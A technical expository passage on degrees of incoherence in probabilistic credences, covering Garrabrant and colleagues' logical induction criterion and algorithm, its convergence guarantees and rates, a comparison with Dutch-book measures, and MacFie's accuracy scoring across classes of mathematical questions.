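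They therefore prefer to drop the assistant. The agent knows that θ is the constant 2/π but starts with the same even spread of credence and updates on the same points, so its credences are incoherent. For a single price P on a constant c, the neutral rate is |c − P|, so an agent who starts with an expected value of 0.5 for θ has a degree of incoherence of about 0.137. The theorem is that this degree falls to zero with probability 1 as the points accumulate, while the agent's credence concentrates on the true value. It requires that the initial credences rule out no value of θ, that the probabilities of the data given each value are coherent, and that different values predict the data differently. Earlier results showed only that an incoherent agent could use Bayes' rule without becoming more incoherent, whereas here using the rule removes the incoherence in the limit.

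The estimate improves slowly. The typical error after n points is about 0.48/√n, or 0.05 after 100 points and 0.005 after 10,000, so each further digit takes a hundred times as many points. At a billion points a second, 10^16 points would take nearly four months, while a standard algorithm finds the sixth digit instantly. Simulation makes more sense for quantities that have no such algorithm.

The result also covers only one quantity at a time. After 10^16 steps of computation, the agent still has a credence of about 0.1 in each possible value of the hundredth decimal digit of pi, which gives a total squared error of about 0.9. However long the agent computes, its credences about some later digits will not have improved.

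### Logical induction

No algorithm can be exactly coherent about all of arithmetic, however much time it has to compute each credence. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that no computable probability distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. Coherence also rules out uncertainty about the output of a program that halts, even if nobody has run it, so Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, proposed working with approximations to coherence.

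*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a second paper from the same year, contains a much stronger proposal. It describes a reasoner who sets a price from 0 to 1 each day for every sentence of a formal language. A price of 0.5 means traders may buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A separate program adds theorems to a growing list, perhaps by searching for proofs in order of length. The reasoner's task is to set sensible prices before the proofs arrive.

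A trader is a program that, on each day n, produces a rule for how many tickets to buy or sell at that day's prices. An efficient trader computes its rule in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. The number of tickets must also vary continuously with the prices. Without this condition, a sentence like "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" might have no stable price, because a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price.

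It may take years to learn which tickets will pay, so the definition needs a way to value them in the meantime. It uses every assignment of true and false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem on the list true. Garrabrant and colleagues call these assignments plausible worlds. Until the list settles the sixth digit of pi, there are plausible worlds in which it is 7. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's net worth, calculated in every plausible world on every day, never falls below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. A reasoner that no efficient trader exploits meets the logical induction criterion and is called a logical inductor.

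Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if "1 + 1 = 2" is true costs 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one a day. If a proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50. Every ticket bought after that earns a guaranteed 50 cents, so the winnings grow without limit.

The agent with credence 0.5 in q and 0.6 in not-q also fails the criterion if the mistake keeps recurring. Suppose a program can quickly write out the sentences q_1, q_2 and so on, and on each day n the price of q_n is 0.5 and the price of its negation is 0.6. A trader that sells the reasoner a ticket on q_n and a ticket on its negation gains 10 cents a day in every plausible world, without knowing which sentences are true. But if the reasoner corrects the prices after 1,000 days, the trader's winnings stop at $100, which the criterion permits.

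Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm. The algorithm lists the efficient traders one by one, limits each trader's budget, and merges them into a single trader, adding one more each day and giving later ones smaller weights. It then searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices always exist because the trades vary continuously with the prices. The merged trader therefore never gains more than $1 in total. Since the budgets cap what the other traders can lose, the merged trader would win without limit if any efficient trader did, so no efficient trader can.

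### What logical inductors learn

Most theorems about logical inductors have the same kind of proof, which describes a trader that would win without limit if the theorem were false.

The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying it when the price was low and selling it when the price was high. The limiting prices are coherent. They are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute, and they give a probability distribution over the consistent ways to assign truth values to the remaining sentences. Coherence in the limit is a weak guarantee on its own, because a reasoner could satisfy it and still be certain of two incompatible claims about a program's output until the day it ran the program.

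A theorem about affine combinations constrains the reasoner's prices even before it has found the relevant proofs. An affine combination is a weighted sum of sentences plus a constant, like a portfolio of tickets and cash. Suppose an efficient program writes out one combination for each day, with bounded weights, and the nth combination is worth at least b in every consistent world. Then its value at the reasoner's day-n prices is at least b, up to an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. For example, exactly one of the ten claims about the nth digit of pi is true, so the day-n prices of those claims must approach a total of 1. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven on some list are true, the prices for each group must approach a total of 3, even while the reasoner has no idea which three are true.

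A Dutch book is a combination of this kind, so the theorem also bears on the earlier measures. Suppose an efficient program chooses one Dutch book a day against the reasoner's prices, with stakes that total $1, and calculates the most that the tickets can pay. If the reasoner is a logical inductor, the guaranteed loss from these books must shrink to zero. The part of neutral/sum that an efficient program can keep finding therefore shrinks to zero, though an opponent with more knowledge might still find guaranteed losses.

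The theorem about pseudorandom sequences covers questions whose answers the reasoner can't yet predict better than by their overall frequency. Consider a list of sentences, each provable or refutable, in which a proportion p are true. The list is pseudorandom if no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can select infinitely many sentences from it in which a different proportion are true. For such a list, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to digits of pi at positions that grow too fast for the digits to be computed in time. If those digits are as unpredictable as they seem, which nobody has proved, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1. The price of each claim later moves to 0 or 1, when the answer becomes known.

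The same theorem with p equal to 1 covers lists of provable statements. If a program can quickly write out such a list, the reasoner comes to give the nth statement a price near 1 by day n, even if its proof won't appear until thousands of days later.

### Two standards for the same credences

The table applies the two standards to prices that are otherwise faultless. The last column gives the verdict of the logical induction criterion.

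| Prices | Neutral/sum for these prices | Can an efficient trader exploit them? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for q_n and 0.6 for not-q_n, on every day n | 0.05 | Yes |
| The same, but only for the first 1,000 days | 0.05 on those days | No |
| 0.1 for each value of the nth hard-to-compute digit, on day n | 0.9 | No, if the digits are unpredictable |
| 0.1 for each value of the sixth digit of pi, every day for ever | 0.9 | Yes, once the digit is on the list |
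| 0 for every sentence, on day 23 only | 1 | No |

The third row has both a 0.9 and an acceptable verdict because the two standards assume different opponents. The opponent in a Dutch book knows every mathematical truth and can choose the best of all possible sets of bets. An efficient trader can use only what it can compute in time, and its profit counts as certain only if it loses in no world that is plausible given the list of theorems. The logical induction criterion therefore allows uncertainty about the digits but still forbids prices for them that don't sum to 1.

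A degree of incoherence applies to one set of credences at one moment, or, for plan incoherence, to credences and plans together, while the logical induction criterion applies only to an infinite sequence of prices. No finite record of prices can violate the criterion, so it can never show that a particular person's credences today are unreasonable.

Neither standard depends on the size of the stakes. Neutral/sum normalises the loss, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues leave the winnings in dollars and ask only whether they are bounded. Multiplying all of a trader's trades by 100 can't make bounded winnings unbounded. But their criterion doesn't measure degrees of incoherence, so a reasoner passes whether it loses $3 or $3 billion to a trader over all time. The criterion again sorts reasoners into two classes, which measures of incoherence were supposed to improve on, although this time computable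 reasoners can be in the better class.

Under the betting measures, an agent need not improve over time, since a constant degree of incoherence of 0.05 is as good on the thousandth day as on the first. A logical inductor has to improve eventually. Seidenfeld and colleagues' theorem lies between the two, because it guarantees improvement for agents who update in a particular way on a particular kind of evidence.

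### How incoherent a logical inductor can be on one day

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a reasoner is a logical inductor. In their example, shown in the last row of the table, someone sets all of the reasoner's prices to 0 on the 23rd day. An opponent could then buy a ticket on any tautology for free.

The algorithm they construct is nearly as bad every day. On any day it gives only finitely many sentences a price above 0, so infinitely many tautologies have a price of 0. Its neutral/sum is therefore always 1, the same as in the ruined case. Its neutral/max is unbounded, because an opponent can get any number of tickets on tautologies for free.

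A price of 0 here may mean only that the reasoner has not considered the sentence, but the prices of sentences it has considered can also conflict. In an example from the paper, the day-17 price of "A and B" is 0.12 while the price of B alone is 0.01, which gives A a probability of 1,200% conditional on B. An opponent who sells the reasoner a ticket on "A and B" and buys one on B gains at least 11 cents on stakes of $2.

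### How fast the incoherence shrinks

How fast a logical inductor's prices become coherent depends on how soon a trader can be sure of its profit. For a sentence and its negation, the profit is certain at once. Suppose the day-n prices of q_n and not-q_n total 1 + d. A trader can sell 2^n·|d| tickets of each kind if d is positive, or buy that many if d is negative, and gain 2^n·d² in every plausible world. An efficient program can calculate this trade. At a logical inductor's prices, the trader's total gain over all days must be finite, so |d| can be at most a constant multiple of 2^(−n/2), a bound that halves every two days.

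The proof that Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm works also gives an estimate of the constant. The merged trader can gain at most $1, and the other traders in it can lose at most $2 of its money. The trader in position k on the list has a weight of at least 2^−(k+1), so it can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+1) dollars. From day k + 10 onwards, the algorithm therefore cannot assign prices of 0.5 and 0.6 to the nth sentence and its negation.

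This result is limited because k can be enormous. If the list orders traders from shortest program to longest, a trader with a 1,000-bit program could be roughly the 2^1000th. Each day also takes longer to compute as the algorithm has to account for more traders, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal".

When a profit depends on a proof that has not yet appeared, the trader has to hold its tickets until it does and limit its bets in the meantime, so mistakes can last much longer. No program can calculate a limit on this delay for each individual theorem. Suppose one could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price must be within that margin of 1 if the sentence is provable. One could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking the price on later days against smaller and smaller margins.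 The search would find a proof of any provable sentence, and the price of an unprovable sentence would eventually fail a check because it settles below 1. This would contradict the fact that no program can decide provability for every sentence of arithmetic.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) identifies a gap in the theory of logical induction, which provides no effective way to calculate how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task and no upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do.

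### Accuracy over many questions

The accuracy argument can also work without possible worlds if we score methods across many questions. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) points out that the best credence for a single mathematical question is its truth value, so a useful comparison of methods has to cover a whole class of questions.

Scoring a method by its worst case doesn't help. If a method's credences were always on the correct side of 0.5, rounding them would answer every question correctly. So if no feasible method can solve a class of questions exactly, every feasible method has a Brier penalty of at least 0.25 on some question in that class. Answering 0.5 to everything always has a penalty of 0.25, so no feasible method has a better worst-case score. MacFie prefers average scores over the questions that arise in practice, among methods that a reasoner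 has the resources to use.

The lucky guesser scored better than the cautious reasoner on a single digit of pi, but averaging over many digits reverses the ranking. The guesser is right about a tenth of the time and scores 2 otherwise, for an average of about 1.8, while the cautious reasoner still averages 0.9.

Logical inductors do well by this standard on pseudorandom lists. If a proportion p of the sentences are true and no efficient rule can pick out a subset with a different proportion, then the long-run average Brier penalty of any efficient rule for setting credences is

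p(1 − p) + the average squared difference between its credences and p.

No efficient rule can average below p(1 − p) in the long run, and a logical inductor reaches this minimum because its prices approach p. For the ten values of an unpredictable digit, each with p equal to 0.1, the minimum is 10 × 0.09, or 0.9, which is the score of the reasoner who gives 0.1 to each value. By the usual definition, all of that score counts as incoherence, even though no efficient method can reduce the average.

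However, a method's average performance is a poor guide to its answer on any one question. MacFie notes that a method can have the right answer to a particular question built into it, and that people may disagree about which class a question belongs to. So a person's credence in the Goldbach conjecture could be arbitrary even if their method is excellent on average. The logical induction criterion has the same weakness, since it permits any price on any single day.

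Later work has mostly changed what the traders trade or how the reasoner uses the prices. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) develops a market for sentences that no finite evidence can settle. It proves that no trader can exploit the prices, using a similar argument in which one trader combines all the others. It also criticises logical induction as hard to extend beyond formal logic. Garrabrant and colleagues were more optimistic, and suggested that the sentences could just as well describe the bits of a webcam image. *Math for AI safety* (2026) proposes using the prices when two programs deal with each other. Each could update its confidence that the other will cooperate while the search for a proof continues.

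Savage's question about how to account for the effort of thinking remains largely open. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm has no obvious way to concentrate on a chosen question, so it can't weigh the value of a digit of pi against the effort of computing it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) comes closer by evaluating an agent's choices instead of its credences. Roughly, the agent must test, infinitely often, every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to obtain high rewards, and follow those that yield the rewards they predict. An agent with limited computing power can satisfy this, and the theory covers bets on remote digits of pi without assuming that the agent can compute them. But it too constrains only long-run behavior, and allows any choice on a single occasion.
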